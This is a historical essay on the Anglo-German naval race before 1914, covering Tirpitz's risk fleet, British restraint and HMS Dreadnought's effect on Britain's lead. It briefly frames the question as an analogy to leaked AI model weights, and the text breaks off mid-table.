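# The Anglo-German Naval Race: Closing a Technology Gap, the Risk of War, and Leaked AI Capability

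## The naval race and the question it is used to answer

The Anglo-German naval race was a contest in warship building between the United Kingdom and the German Empire in the years before the First World War. It began with a German navy law of 1898, intensified after Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a new kind of battleship, in 1906, and was largely over by 1912. Britain kept the larger fleet throughout. The two countries went to war in August 1914, and people have argued ever since about what part, if any, the race played in causing the war.

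### An island and a land power

In 1900 Britain governed the largest empire in the world with a small volunteer army and relied on the Royal Navy for its safety. About 58 per cent of the calories its people consumed came from overseas, and its factories ran on imported materials. An enemy who could keep merchant ships out of British ports could have defeated Britain without invading. Britain wanted what naval writers call command of the sea, which is the ability to move one's own ships freely and to stop the enemy from moving his.

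In March 1889 Lord George Hamilton, First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister responsible for the navy), gave the House of Commons a subtler account of the danger. According to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, he did not believe that ten or even twenty enemy cruisers could cut off the country's food. He worried about the fear of what such ships might do. When war broke out, freight prices could jump, and one branch of a trade could stop, halting others that depended on it. Only "perfect confidence in our naval strength" would prevent this. On that reasoning, a fleet that would probably win was too small, because merchants and shipowners had to believe in it before any battle.

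Germany, by contrast, had been a single state only since 1871, lay between France and Russia, and depended mainly on its army. It had reasons to want a navy, because its trade was growing quickly and it had recently acquired colonies. A defeat at sea would have meant losing trade and overseas territory, but it would have been very unlikely to let an enemy take Berlin.

Kaiser Wilhelm II, who came to the throne in 1888, had wanted a great fleet since boyhood. In 1897 he gave the Imperial Naval Office to Alfred Tirpitz (von Tirpitz from 1901), who had made his name in torpedoes. Tirpitz needed money from the Reichstag, the elected parliament, which had repeatedly cut the requests of his predecessor, Admiral von Hollmann. *The German Fleet* (Hurd, 1915), an unsympathetic British wartime book, still credits Tirpitz with great skill in handling the Reichstag. It says he argued patiently and smiled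 instead of thumping the table as Hollmann had, and paid for an elaborate press bureau.

Three men matter most on the British side. Admiral Sir John Fisher was First Sea Lord, the professional head of the navy, from 1904 to 1910. He brought the strongest ships back to home waters and set up the committee that designed the Dreadnought. Sir Edward Grey ran foreign policy from the end of 1905. Winston Churchill resisted the navy's demands for money as a young minister in 1908 and 1909, but after becoming First Lord of the Admiralty in 1911 he had to defend larger demands.

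### How the two navies counted

Both admiralties measured strength in capital ships, the largest class of warship. These included battleships and battlecruisers. Battlecruisers carried battleship guns but gave up some armour for speed. Older battleships, which historians call pre-dreadnoughts, had four heavy guns and many smaller ones. For example, Hurd lists four 12-inch guns, twelve 6-inch guns and sixteen 12-pounders for the British Majestic class of the 1890s, ships of about 15,000 tons. HMS Dreadnought, launched in February 1906, had turbine engines and a main armament of heavy guns of a single calibre. Its name came to mean any modern capital ship armed mainly with guns of one large calibre.

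Britain decided how many such ships to own by the two-power standard, the rule that its navy should at least equal the next two navies combined. Hamilton set out the rule in his 1889 speech, presenting it as the leading idea in earlier ministers' statements. He measured supremacy by the number of battleships Britain could put into line. A resolution in Hansard's report of 1 April 1889 proposed up to £21.5 million for new ships, and the Naval Defence Act of that year adopted the programme. Hamilton later told a questioner, in an exchange recorded in Hansard as *British and Foreign Navies*, that by 1894 the fleet would equal any two foreign navies in fighting power. In practice, this meant the French and Russian navies.

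In March 1912, in a speech recorded in Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13* (1912), Churchill told the Commons why he was dropping the two-power rule. He said that France and Russia had once been the next two naval powers and Britain's likeliest enemies, but that the danger now came from one navy, under one government, within easy reach of British shores. Some people had tried to keep the rule by counting the United States as the second power, but Churchill thought this took away most of its sense. He replaced it with a 60 per cent lead over Germany in dreadnoughts, or sixteen ships to ten. He added that such a modest margin would be enough only while Britain still had a large surplus of good pre-dreadnoughts, and that the ratio would have to rise as those ships aged.

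Churchill returned to the subject that July, in the debate printed as Hansard's *Additional Number of Men and Boys*, and pointed to two features of sea power that help to explain why both sides argued so hard over numbers. The first was that a fleet on manoeuvres could fight as soon as its crews had brought the ammunition up to the guns, whereas an army had to mobilise first, which was slow and which neighbours were bound to notice. The second was that a large ship took two to three years to build, sometimes four, and an officer took six or seven years to train. A government that found itself short of battleships in a crisis could not make up the shortage until long after the crisis was over, so much of the quarrel was about ships that had not yet been built.

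### The race in outline, 1898 to 1914

In 1898 Germany had only four modern battleships in commission, each under 10,000 tons, and Hurd regards even these as coast-defence ships because they carried so little coal. Wilhelm signed the first navy law on 10 April 1898. The second, in June 1900, doubled the planned number of battleships. The Reichstagsprotokolle, the German parliamentary record, give the vote on the fleet's new strength as 199 to 107. The second law was based on Tirpitz's risk theory, which claimed that a German fleet Britain could not fight without unacceptable losses would deter Britain and win concessions. His office worked out the theory in a draft memorandum reprinted in GHDI's *The "Risk Fleet"*.

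British ministers noticed, but for some years they had other worries. According to the historian Dirk Bönker's encyclopedia article *The Making of a Naval Race*, in 1914-1918-online, France and Russia, the defence of a worldwide empire and the need to save money shaped British building more than Germany did until well after 1906. Over these years France and Russia ceased to be rivals. Britain allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Japan destroyed most of the Russian fleet in 1904 and 1905.

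Britain launched Dreadnought in the middle of this, in February 1906. Germany adopted the new type in its third naval law that spring and raised its rate of building in a fourth law in 1908. In 1909 many people in Britain believed that Germany was secretly building even faster, and the Liberal government ordered eight capital ships in a single year and raised taxes to pay for them. Talks on limiting the two fleets failed more than once, most notably after Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin in February 1912. Germany passed a fifth law that May. According to 1914-1918-online, by the summer of 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts built or under construction and Germany had 26. Britain declared war on 4 August, after German troops had entered Belgium.

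The table compares the five laws. The right-hand column gives the fleet Germany was to have once it had carried out each law, not the fleet it had at the time. "Large cruiser" was the German legal term for armoured cruisers and, from 1908, battlecruisers.

| Law | What it authorised | Planned battleships / large cruisers / small cruisers |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | A fleet of fixed size within six years, including seven new battleships; replacement of each battleship after 25 years | 19 / 12 / 30 |
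| 1900 | A second fleet flagship, two more squadrons of eight battleships, and more reserve ships | 38 / 14 / 38 |
| 1906 | Six more large cruisers and 48 more torpedo boats; three large ships a year, now of the new types | 38 / 20 / 38 |
| 1908 | Replacement of battleships after 20 years instead of 25; four capital ships a year for four years | 38 / 20 / 38 |
| 1912 | Three more battleships and two small cruisers, a third active squadron, 72 submarines, 15,000 more men | 41 / 20 / 40 |

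These measures differed from an ordinary naval budget in their legal form. Earlier German governments had announced programmes of ten or twelve years, but the Reichstag had voted the money one year at a time and cut it when it liked. Tirpitz had the size of the fleet, the date for reaching it and the working life of each ship written into statute, so that a later Reichstag could not refuse the money without breaking its own law. According to Hurd, Tirpitz argued that shipyards and armour-plate makers would not invest in plant useful only for warships unless they could count on steady orders. The deputies who objected said that they were giving away the power of the purse, and Hurd agreed.

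The form also explains how the law of 1908 could matter so much without changing the totals. Thirty-eight battleships with a life of 25 years need about one and a half replacements a year. With a life of 20 years they need nearly two, and twenty large cruisers on the same cycle add one more, for a permanent rate of almost three capital ships a year. Every old ship that left the list made room for a dreadnought, so the fleet could grow much stronger while its size on paper stayed the same.

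The totals for 1912 mislead in a similar way, because three extra battleships look like a small addition. The Spectator (1912) reported them in a few lines. According to Hansard, Churchill told the Commons that he was less concerned about the new ships than about how much of the fleet would be ready to fight. The number of battleships and large cruisers with full crews, ready in any season, would rise from 21 to 33, and nearly four-fifths of the German navy would be permanently manned, a proportion for which he knew no precedent. He also said that German naval spending in 1912 would have been about £11 million under the law of 1900, but was in fact nearly £23 million. Churchill was asking Parliament for money and had every reason to make the new law sound formidable, though the strengths he quoted came from a published statute that anyone could check.

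### The question

Almost as soon as the First World War began, people in Britain, Germany and the United States said that the naval race had led directly to it. During the Cold War, writers studied the case for lessons about deterrence between the Americans and the Soviets. Historians have since become less sure of these interpretations. According to 1914-1918-online, scholars of German policy still stress how serious the German challenge was, while many historians of the Royal Navy think Germany mattered less to British planning than older accounts suggest.

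These uses of the story depend on whether war becomes more likely when a challenger reduces the leader's advantage in one decisive weapon, which is a narrower question than what caused the First World War.

Two of the words people use in answering it are parity, meaning rough equality of strength between two rivals, and preponderance, meaning clear superiority of one over the other. No agreed number separates them. Tirpitz aimed at two German capital ships for every three British, which would leave Britain with 1.5 times the German strength. Churchill's rule for dreadnoughts came to 1.6 times. The two figures are close, though not quite comparable, since Churchill was also relying on his older ships. Tirpitz expected his ratio to give Germany a real fighting chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and 1.6 was the lowest ratio Churchill would accept.

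A technology gap is the leader's advantage in one weapon or technology, as distinct from its advantage in total national power, and one can change without the other. Dreadnought's launch left Britain's shipyards, revenue and empire unchanged, yet Sandhaus argues in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the new ship eliminated Britain's existing advantage by making all earlier designs obsolete. Churchill gave the older ships more weight. In March 1912 he said, according to Hansard, that if every dreadnought in the world sank that night, British superiority would be greater than before, because Britain had so many older ships left. How far the gap had closed depends on how much military value those pre-dreadnoughts still had.

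People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence because the weights of a leading AI model can be copied as a file. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the software to run them they make up a working system. A leak is any loss of control over the weights, whether by theft, insider disclosure or unauthorised publication. It might give a rival at once what the leader had spent years and a great deal of money developing, and it is not obvious whether the two would then be more or less likely to fight.

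## Tirpitz's plan and the years before the fleet was ready

In January 1896 Kaiser Wilhelm sent a telegram congratulating Paul Kruger, president of the Transvaal in southern Africa, on defeating a raid by armed men from British territory. The British public was furious, and Germany could not have helped Kruger in a fight. A few weeks later Tirpitz called the episode a blunder in *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, a letter to the retired Admiral von Stosch, and worked out how a war with Britain would go.

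Tirpitz expected Germany to lose. British warships would quickly catch the German cruisers overseas, which had no German ports to coal in. In home waters the fleet might beat off one badly run attack near Heligoland, an island off the German North Sea coast, but it could not survive a second. If the British fought competently, they would seize the island of Borkum, close the North Sea and the Baltic, take the colonies and destroy German trade, and Germany would have to give in unless France came to its aid. Tirpitz saw only one other chance, which he called an act of desperation. Germany might mobilise a few days faster than Britain, and could use those days to send everything it had into the Thames, capture merchant ships and shell parts of London in the hope of a quick settlement.

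He advised Germany to act less aggressively and build a modern fleet over the next twelve years. Once it had two or three modern squadrons with supporting cruisers, he wrote, London would respect Germany "under all circumstances and in all matters". Such a fleet would still be far smaller than the British one, and the letter doesn't really explain why it would have this effect. Tirpitz tried to explain this with his risk theory.

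### From the memoranda to the law of 1900

In April 1897 Wilhelm told his naval staffs to plan a fleet half as large as the French and Russian fleets combined. Tirpitz came back from East Asia to take over the Naval Office and, at an interview on 15 June, persuaded Wilhelm to plan against Britain instead. *The German School of Naval Thought and the Origins of the Tirpitz Plan* (Hobson, 1996) quotes the notes for that interview and a longer memorandum from July. Tirpitz argued in June that Germany could not fight Britain with cruisers because it lacked overseas bases and was poorly located, so everything depended on a battle fleet between Heligoland and the Thames. In July he added that a fleet designed for the worst case would also serve against France or Russia. He also wrote that Britain was the opponent against which Germany most needed "a certain measure of sea power as a political power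 factor".

By the autumn of 1899 Tirpitz was ready to ask for twice as many ships. He told Wilhelm that geography, conscription, torpedo boats, tactical training and a single command under the monarch would give Germany a good chance even in a war against Britain. He also thought such a war unlikely, because Britain would lose any inclination to fight, partly for general political reasons and partly because a businessman would see that an attack would be unprofitable. Wilhelm could then, he believed, carry on a great overseas policy.

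The preamble to the navy law of 1900 contains the public version of the argument. According to the preamble, the greatest naval power would not usually be able to concentrate all its ships against Germany. Even if it did and won, it would lose so many ships that its own position in the world would no longer be safe. That danger would have to come from other countries, since a British fleet that had just destroyed the German one would have nothing more to fear from Germany.

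Officials in Tirpitz's budget department had worked out the figures in February 1900, in the draft memorandum that GHDI reprints. Under the first navy law the German battle fleet was one-third the size of the British, and under the second it would be two-thirds. They expected readers to object that Britain would simply build more, and replied that the number of ships a navy must replace grows in proportion to its fleet. They calculated that by 1920 Britain would have to build nearly three times the whole German fleet of the first law just to replace old ships. They also thought that Britain would run short of sailors. Germany meant to keep two-thirds of its battle-fleet tonnage in service, while Britain kept only one-third, and they did not expect that to change because Britain was known to have trouble recruiting.

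Tirpitz's long-standing goal was a fleet of 60 capital ships. The historian Matthew Seligmann explains that Britain would have needed at least 90 to be certain of beating such a fleet, and that Tirpitz thought 90 was more than the British government could pay for or the navy could man. If each ship serves for twenty years, maintaining a fleet of 60 requires building three ships a year, and maintaining 90 requires four and a half. Tirpitz was betting that Britain would not sustain that higher rate, but Britain slightly exceeded it. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, counts 45 British dreadnoughts for 1914, which took about nine years to build, or roughly five a year.

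### What two ships against three are worth

The target of two German ships to three British grew out of a doctrine that Tirpitz had written for a different purpose. In 1894, as chief of staff at the naval High Command, he wrote in Service Memorandum IX that a fleet attacking an enemy in the enemy's own waters needed to be at least one-third stronger. He took the figure from the age of sail. The attacker needed the extra strength because the weaker side would probably stay in harbour, and the attacker would have to spread out ships to control the sea while keeping enough together to win if the enemy came out.

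Volker Berghahn, a historian of the German fleet whom Hobson quotes, suggested that Tirpitz later reversed the rule. If an attacker needed a third more ships, a defender with a third fewer had just about a fair chance. Hobson points out that these ratios are different, since a third more than 60 is 80, but 60 is a third fewer than 90. By the rule of 1894, a British fleet of 80 was already strong enough to destroy 60 German ships or shut them in port, and a fleet of 90 would be 50 percent larger than the German one. Tirpitz did not always use the same ratio. For some time he was willing to make a political agreement with Britain at four British ships to three German, and in 1911 he claimed that three to two would give Germany a good defensive chance. Such a view was not unusual, since according to Sandhaus many naval strategists believed that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent had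 an even chance of winning.

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a formula in 1914 that gives a rough check on that belief, though it came too late for Tirpitz to have planned with it. The formula assumes that all the ships are equally good and that each can fire at any enemy ship. Each side then loses ships at a rate proportional to the number of enemy ships still firing. If B and G are the numbers of British and German ships and k is the rate at which one ship destroys others, then dB/dt = −kG and dG/dt = −kB, so B² − G² stays constant throughout the battle. The larger fleet does more damage at the start, which reduces the fire it faces afterwards, so its lead in ships grows as the battle goes on.

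With 90 British ships against 60 German, the difference of the squares is 8,100 − 3,600 = 4,500. When Germany has lost all 60 ships, Britain has lost 23 and has about 67 left, the square root of 4,500. The table repeats the calculation for cases in which part of a British fleet of 90 is away on other stations.

| British ships in the battle (against 60 German) | British ships left after the battle | Total British fleet afterwards |
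|---|---|---|
| 90 | 67 | 67 |
| 80 | 53 | 63 |
| 70 | 36 | 56 |
| 60 | 0 (both fleets destroyed) | 30 |

Sending the first ten ships elsewhere reduces Britain's final total by only four ships. Sending a second ten reduces it by seven more, and a third ten by another 26. Sending a few British ships elsewhere therefore hardly helped Tirpitz, who needed nearly the full third of the British fleet to be absent.

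Better training could not easily have made up the difference, although the officials of 1900 relied on it. Because a fleet's strength in the formula rises with the square of its number of ships, 60 ships are equal to 90 only if each is (90/60)², or 2.25, times as effective. Hobson calls it wishful thinking to expect such a large advantage over the biggest and most experienced navy in the world. The formula ignores the fact that real fleets break off before they are annihilated, and that mines and torpedoes can sink a battleship with no other battleship present. Tirpitz, a torpedo specialist, counted on such things. The figures are useful for comparing cases but should not be read as forecasts.

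They are also relevant to the second step in the preamble, the claim that victory would ruin the victor. Losing 23 ships out of 90 is a heavy loss, but whether it would have been ruinous depended on who else had a navy and wanted to use it. In 1898 France had 29 battleships of all classes and Russia had 15, 44 in total, so 67 survivors would have been enough to face both. France and Russia might have built more by 1920. But Britain could have withstood the loss if it was on good terms with either of them, so Tirpitz's deterrent worked only if Britain remained on bad terms with both.

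### A dispersed and friendless Britain

In 1900 both conditions looked plausible. Britain's newest battleships were in the Mediterranean, facing the French, and the Channel Squadron had only a few ageing ships. Admiral von der Goltz, a former chief of the German naval staff, said openly at the time that Britain had to scatter its forces all over the world, would need time to recall them, and could not abandon every overseas station even in an emergency. The German fleet could stay together in European waters. Britain's relations with both France and Russia were poor, and with the Boer War going badly, few people on the Continent wished the British well.

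Tirpitz's plan assumed that Britain would always be at odds with France and Russia and would always keep many of its battleships overseas. By 1907 Britain had reached agreements with Japan, France and Russia and recalled its battleships to home waters, so neither assumption held. A British government could change both policies, and the growth of a German fleet across the North Sea was a reason to do so.

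Another weakness, which Tirpitz had noticed himself, was that the plan relied on the British fleet coming to fight near the German coast, and it might not. Chancellor Caprivi had warned the Reichstag in 1893 that a western sea power would probably close the exits of the North Sea from a distance instead of watching the German ports. Hobson cites notes from June 1897 in which Tirpitz imagines the German fleet waiting for an enemy who does not come, while France, with little effort, stops between two-thirds and three-quarters of Germany's imports in the Channel and north of Britain. Tirpitz then adds that this is not his business. Britain was better placed than France to do the same thing, and if it did, neither 60 ships nor 90 would have a battle to fight.

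Historians disagree about how to explain a plan with such gaps. Paul Kennedy, who studied the naval archives after the Second World War, concluded that a fleet in harbour could not put pressure on Britain in a colonial dispute. He suspected that Tirpitz's final aim was a fleet larger than Britain's, which would at least have made military sense. Hobson accepts that this is possible but thinks Tirpitz also believed what he said. In Hobson's account, Tirpitz had taken from the American writer Alfred Thayer Mahan the idea that sea power brings a country influence in peacetime almost regardless of how its fleet would do in a war. Tirpitz needed some reason to believe in a fleet too small to win, because one big enough to win would have forced Britain to act.

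One can defend Tirpitz a little further than Hobson does. A fleet can deter an attacker without being able to defeat him, as long as he would lose more than he gained by attacking, and no British cabinet would have given up 23 battleships for an island in the Pacific. But Tirpitz underrated Britain's option of building more ships instead of fighting him or making concessions. Building cost money but risked no lives, and every extra ship reduced the losses Britain could expect in a battle.

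### The danger zone

The fleet would take many years to build, and Tirpitz worried about what Britain might do in the meantime. He and his colleagues called these years the danger zone, because Germany would have enough ships to alarm Britain but too few to resist it. Hobson quotes a comparison of Germany to ancient Athens, which had to finish the long walls to its harbour before the stronger Spartans could interfere. Tirpitz may have heard the comparison from the Kaiser or from the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow.

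According to Sandhaus, the danger zone would last until Germany had two ships for every three of Britain's. The naval historian Herwig, in his *Introduction* to a study of the fleet, estimates that the 60 capital ships would not have been ready to challenge the Royal Navy until 1922 or later, more than twenty years after the second navy law. Even that date was not firm, because the end of the danger zone depended on the ratio between the two fleets, and Britain controlled the size of its own. If Britain doubled its building, Germany could build every ship its navy laws required and still be no closer to safety.

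Tirpitz paced the fleet's expansion to avoid provoking a British attack. He asked for ships in instalments, stayed vague about the fleet's final size, and held that Germany should not negotiate with Britain over the fleet until it was complete. In November 1905 he considered asking for another double squadron, which would have brought the battle fleet to between 50 and 60 ships in one announcement. According to Hobson, he decided against it because he thought it would shift the balance of power so much that Britain would feel forced to strike first. He asked for six large cruisers instead. Tirpitz was deliberately staying below what he believed to be the limit, so the absence of a British attack does not show that a larger programme would have been safe.

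### Copenhagen

In September 1807 a British force bombarded Copenhagen, the capital of a neutral country, and took away the Danish fleet so that Napoleon could not use it. Seligmann describes the resulting "Copenhagen complex" in Germany, a fear that British battleships would appear off the coast without warning and destroy the new German navy in harbour. He compares it with the British fear of a sudden German invasion, which was the subject of many popular novels.

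The fear became acute at the end of 1904. In October a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently taking them for torpedo boats, and for some days Britain and Russia seemed close to war. German firms were supplying the Russian fleet with coal. Part of the British press blamed Germany for the tension, and one or two journals suggested that the Royal Navy should deal with the German fleet while it was still small. In December the Admiralty announced that it was moving more of its fleet towards home waters. Wilhelm and some of his advisers thought Britain might be about to attack.

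In February 1905 Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty, told an audience in Hampshire that if war came, the Royal Navy would strike before the other side had read in the newspapers that war had been declared. Lee later complained that the press had misreported him. Taken literally, he was saying that the navy would act quickly once Britain had declared war, as every admiralty hoped to do, and not proposing to start one. But he held office and was speaking only weeks after the winter's alarm, and Wilhelm protested to the British ambassador.

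By the usual account, Fisher suggested to King Edward VII late in 1904, and again in 1908, that the navy should "Copenhagen" the German fleet, meaning destroy the ships in port without a declaration of war. The King reportedly answered the first time that Fisher must be mad. Much of what is known about these conversations comes from Fisher, who enjoyed shocking his listeners and improved his stories as he got older, so the exact words may not be accurate. There is little doubt that he held the opinion. He seems to have meant it partly as policy and partly to frighten the Germans, and it is hard to say in what proportion.

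Some of this talk reached Germany and helped to cause a final scare in January 1907, when a rumour spread through the naval port of Kiel that Fisher was coming. Parents kept their children home from school for two days, and the alarm reached the Berlin stock exchange. No British fleet was on its way. Ministers were very unlikely to have been preparing an attack on the German fleet, because they were saving money on their own by building fewer ships. On Sandhaus's figures, the British government paid for four capital ships in the budget of 1905–06, three in each of the next two years, and two in 1908–09.

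German leaders kept citing the danger in arguments among themselves. Around the end of 1908, Bülow asked Tirpitz in writing whether the German people could calmly face the prospect of a British attack on the fleet before it became too strong. Bülow hoped the question would force Tirpitz to make concessions to Britain, but Tirpitz took it as a desertion. By then, Bönker writes, Germans feared an imminent British strike, and people in Britain suspected the Germans of building in secret.

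### Why Britain did not strike first

The evidence that Britain considered an attack consists of a few newspaper articles, an ambiguous speech by a junior minister, and suggestions by Fisher, the professional head of the navy, to a king who had no power to order a war. No known record shows a cabinet discussing a surprise peacetime attack as a possible policy. This does not prove that nobody in government thought about it, since ministers do not always write such things down. Still, Fisher was well placed to press the idea, and he made no headway with it.

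One reason Britain did not attack the German fleet before it was ready was that, by Bönker's dating, most British policymakers did not see Germany as the main problem until well after 1906. Tirpitz (1920), in *England und die deutsche Flotte*, an extract from his memoirs, recalled that the British did not at first take his fleet seriously because they thought Germany was spending too little to produce a first-class navy. Seligmann objects to histories that overstate this, and points out that the Naval Intelligence Department was writing about the German danger from the start of the century. Both claims can be true, because intelligence officers could study a future enemy while the cabinet, which would have had to order any attack, paid for ships to meet a more immediate one.

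Britain also stood to lose more than it would gain by attacking the fleet. An attack would have begun a war with the strongest army in Europe, which Britain could not reach and which might have turned on France. It would also have achieved less than the attack on Denmark in 1807. Denmark was a small country and could not soon replace its fleet, whereas German yards launched five battleships in 1901 alone, and sinking ships in Kiel harbour would have left the yards, the steelworks and the navy law intact. Britain would have gained a few years and made a permanent enemy. Tirpitz often said that the City of London made British policy. If he was right, he had less reason to fear an attack, since bankers and shipowners had little to gain from a war with one of their largest customers.

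British officials also had reason to care how an unprovoked attack would look. Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office argued in a January 1907 memorandum, available in German History in Documents and Images, that other countries might combine against one that dominated the sea. It could avoid this only if its policy fitted the general wishes of mankind and served the vital interests of most other nations, above all their independence. Crowe was deeply suspicious of Germany and had no wish to spare it, but by his reasoning the surest way to unite other countries against the Royal Navy was to use it as it had been used at Copenhagen. Many Liberals had also campaigned in the January 1906 election on spending less on arms, and a government that depended on them would have had trouble explaining to voters a war it had started without warning.

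The remaining reason, Britain's confidence that it could outbuild Germany, mattered more as the German fleet grew. A government that believes it can keep its lead by spending more has little need to gamble on an attack, and after 1908 Britain did spend more. This confidence cannot explain Britain's restraint in the early years, when it was hardly racing Germany at all. The German fleet was then at its weakest and easiest to destroy, but few ministers thought it worth destroying. By the time they had come to regard Germany as the chief rival, they could respond by building more ships, which was safer than attacking.

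Tirpitz later thought the danger had been smaller than he had feared. In 1920 he named only one moment when relations with Britain had been truly dangerous, the Moroccan crisis of 1911. He was defending his life's work and had a strong motive to deny that the fleet had brought Germany close to war. Even so, that crisis was a quarrel over Morocco, and it came when Germany already had a large modern fleet, well after the years in which he had expected Britain to be most tempted to attack.

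## What HMS Dreadnought did to Britain's lead

Tirpitz aimed for two German ships for every three British, on the assumption that ships on the two sides were about equally powerful. When HMS Dreadnought joined the Royal Navy in December 1906, it was more powerful than any other battleship afloat, including the several dozen that Britain already owned. Critics accused Britain of throwing away its lead, and some historians still think it did.

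### The ship

According to John Abbatiello's article on Dreadnought in 1914-1918-Online, the ship had ten 12-inch guns and no medium guns. The ten guns were in five twin turrets, one at the bow, one on each side of the bridge and two on the centreline behind. Eight of the ten could fire to either side, compared with four in an older ship.

Guns of one size were easier to aim at long range. At 10,000 yards a shell was in the air for ten seconds or more while both ships moved, so gunners found the range by firing, watching where the shells splashed and correcting. When several calibres fired at once, an officer could not easily tell which guns had made which splashes, and each calibre needed a different correction. Eight identical guns fired together made one group of splashes and needed one correction. Using one calibre also simplified ammunition storage.

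Fisher, the First Sea Lord, had not always wanted big guns. *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, a 2010 article by Ross, describes him as a long-standing supporter of medium guns, which fired fast enough for gunners to correct their aim quickly. The heavy guns of the 1890s fired so slowly that every miss meant a long wait for the next shot. By 1905 Fisher's advisers were assuring him that heavy guns would soon fire faster and more accurately, and he was interested in a calculating device by the inventor Arthur Pollen that promised to solve the problem of hitting at long range. Ross also thinks the money saved by stocking one type of gun and shell probably mattered at least as much as the guns' performance.

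The case for fighting at long range therefore depended partly on equipment that was not yet ready. The navy did come to rely on long-range fire. Seligmann (2015), in *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory*, quotes British battle orders from 1912 and 1914 telling ships to open a slow fire at about 15,000 yards, or eight and a half miles, in good weather. The growing range of torpedoes was another reason to fight from further away.

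Speed allowed a fleet to choose its distance from the enemy. Dreadnought was the first battleship with steam turbines, and it could sustain almost 21 knots. Older ships could reach 15 to 18 knots, but their piston engines needed long overhauls and were liable to break down if run at full power for long. A ship that was three knots faster could open or close the range by about 6,000 yards in an hour. It could stay at a distance where its heavy guns could hit and an enemy's medium guns were of little use, or leave if outnumbered.

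The navy built Dreadnought in Portsmouth Dockyard in just over a year, when a large warship normally took two. (Abbatiello dates the start of work to February 1906, but the ship was launched that month.) World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race* describes an 18,000-ton ship built in twelve months and treats that pace as repeatable. But according to Ross, Sir William White, a former head of British warship design, complained in April 1906 that the dockyard had met its schedule by using parts ordered for other ships, which disrupted work elsewhere and could not be done every year. White also thought the official price of £1.68 million was far too low. A ship of the Lord Nelson class, the last British pre-dreadnoughts, cost about £1.5 million.

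Dreadnought could fire as many heavy guns to one side as two older battleships. But under Lanchester's formula, a fleet's strength grows with the square of the number of ships and only in proportion to each ship's firepower. Doubling a ship's firepower without changing how much damage it can take therefore makes it worth only about 1.4 older ships, the square root of two. This crude estimate ignores speed and range, which favoured Dreadnought, and medium guns, which would have helped the older ship in a close fight. It still suggests that a pre-dreadnought had a good deal of value after 1906.

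### Did Britain cancel its own lead?

The case against Fisher is that building Dreadnought erased Britain's lead in existing ships. Skold (2023), in *The Race with No Finish Line*, counts 39 British capital ships and 8 German ones in 1898. If Germany had built four ships a year from then on and Britain three, Germany would have drawn level after 31 years. But if a new type of ship makes all the existing ones worthless, both countries start from zero, and the one that builds four a year is ahead after the first year.

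Ross summarises a careful version of this argument that John Brooks, a historian of naval gunnery, made in 2007. For decades the Admiralty had avoided introducing radical new designs, letting other countries innovate and relying on British shipyards to overtake them. Brooks thinks Fisher should have kept to this policy and gone on improving the older type, because Germany had to respond to Dreadnought. He believes a slower approach would have delayed the next stage of the race without endangering Britain.

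If Britain had not built Dreadnought, another navy would probably have built a similar ship soon. In 1903 the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published a plan for a battleship with twelve 12-inch guns, which he described as ideal for the British fleet. The same year, an American lieutenant, Homer Poundstone, proposed one with twelve 11-inch guns. Abbatiello writes that the Admiralty learned of American, Italian and Japanese plans for such ships and designed Dreadnought to build one first. Japan laid down the Satsuma in 1905, intending all its heavy guns to be the same size, but finished it with two sizes. The United States laid down the South Carolina and the Michigan in December 1906, the month Dreadnought entered service, and completed them early in 1910.

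These dates support both Brooks and his opponents. The older battleships were going to lose value whatever Britain did, but this might have happened about three years later than it did. Britain normally took two years to build a battleship and the Americans took more than three, so the Admiralty could probably have waited for the American ships and still finished one to match them soon after. Waiting would have been risky, because the Admiralty could not be sure how quickly Germany or anyone else would build.

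Ross's better objection is that Brooks hardly mentions the battlecruisers. In 1905 the Admiralty had also ordered three ships of the Invincible class, fast cruisers of battleship size with 12-inch guns. Another Lord Nelson would have looked as slow and undergunned next to them as next to Dreadnought. To protect the value of its old fleet, Britain would have had to give up the Invincibles too, which Fisher wanted even more than Dreadnought.

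The Admiralty itself still planned to use its older battleships. Its war plan of March 1909, described in *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory*, used destroyers to watch the German coast, with cruisers behind them and two battle fleets behind the cruisers. The main fleet, based in Scotland, had the "22 best battleships". The "25 next best" were to guard the south, between the Channel and the Wash, and might also cut off a German retreat. By then Britain had ordered only twelve capital ships of the new types, including some battlecruisers, and several were unfinished. At least 35 of the 47 battleships in the plan must therefore have been pre-dreadnoughts. Churchill's 60 per cent rule still relied on such ships three years later.

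Germany also had older ships, but they were fewer and smaller. Dreadnought reduced the value of Britain's surplus of old battleships but did not eliminate it. That advantage would have eventually disappeared anyway as the ships aged, and Dreadnought ended it a few years sooner.

### What the change cost Germany

Dreadnought also interrupted German battleship building. Germany laid down no battleship between August 1905 and July 1907, when it began Nassau, its first dreadnought. By then Dreadnought had been in service for more than half a year.

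The new ships cost more everywhere. A Dreadnought officially cost 12 per cent more than a Lord Nelson, and White thought the real difference was greater. Germany had to make a larger jump in size, because its last pre-dreadnoughts displaced only about 13,000 tons. Larger ships also needed larger docks and deeper harbour channels.

Germany's dreadnoughts were also too big for the Kiel Canal. The canal, opened in 1895, let German warships pass between the Baltic and the North Sea without sailing around Denmark, so one fleet could serve in either sea. This was one of Germany's few geographical advantages over Britain. Germany began widening the canal in 1907 and finished in June 1914. Until then, its dreadnoughts had to sail around Denmark, past waters where a British fleet might be waiting. Germany had to pay for all this construction on top of the ships themselves.

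Fisher does not deserve credit for planning all of this. Germany would have had to widen the canal whenever it built ships of that size, and American or Japanese dreadnoughts would have pushed it toward building them. The costs gave Britain about two years but did not make Germany stop, and the effect on the naval balance depended on how Britain used that time.

### How Britain used its head start

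Britain used them to save money. In November 1905 an official statement of naval policy, the Cawdor memorandum, had said that Britain needed to order four large armoured ships a year. The Liberals, who took office the following month, ordered fewer. The table gives the totals for each year, based on Sondhaus's figures for the British budgets and the annual rates of three and then four ships in the German laws. The last column shows what would have happened if Britain had kept to four a year.

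| Budget year | British total ordered | German total ordered | British ships per German ship | Ratio if Britain had ordered four a year |
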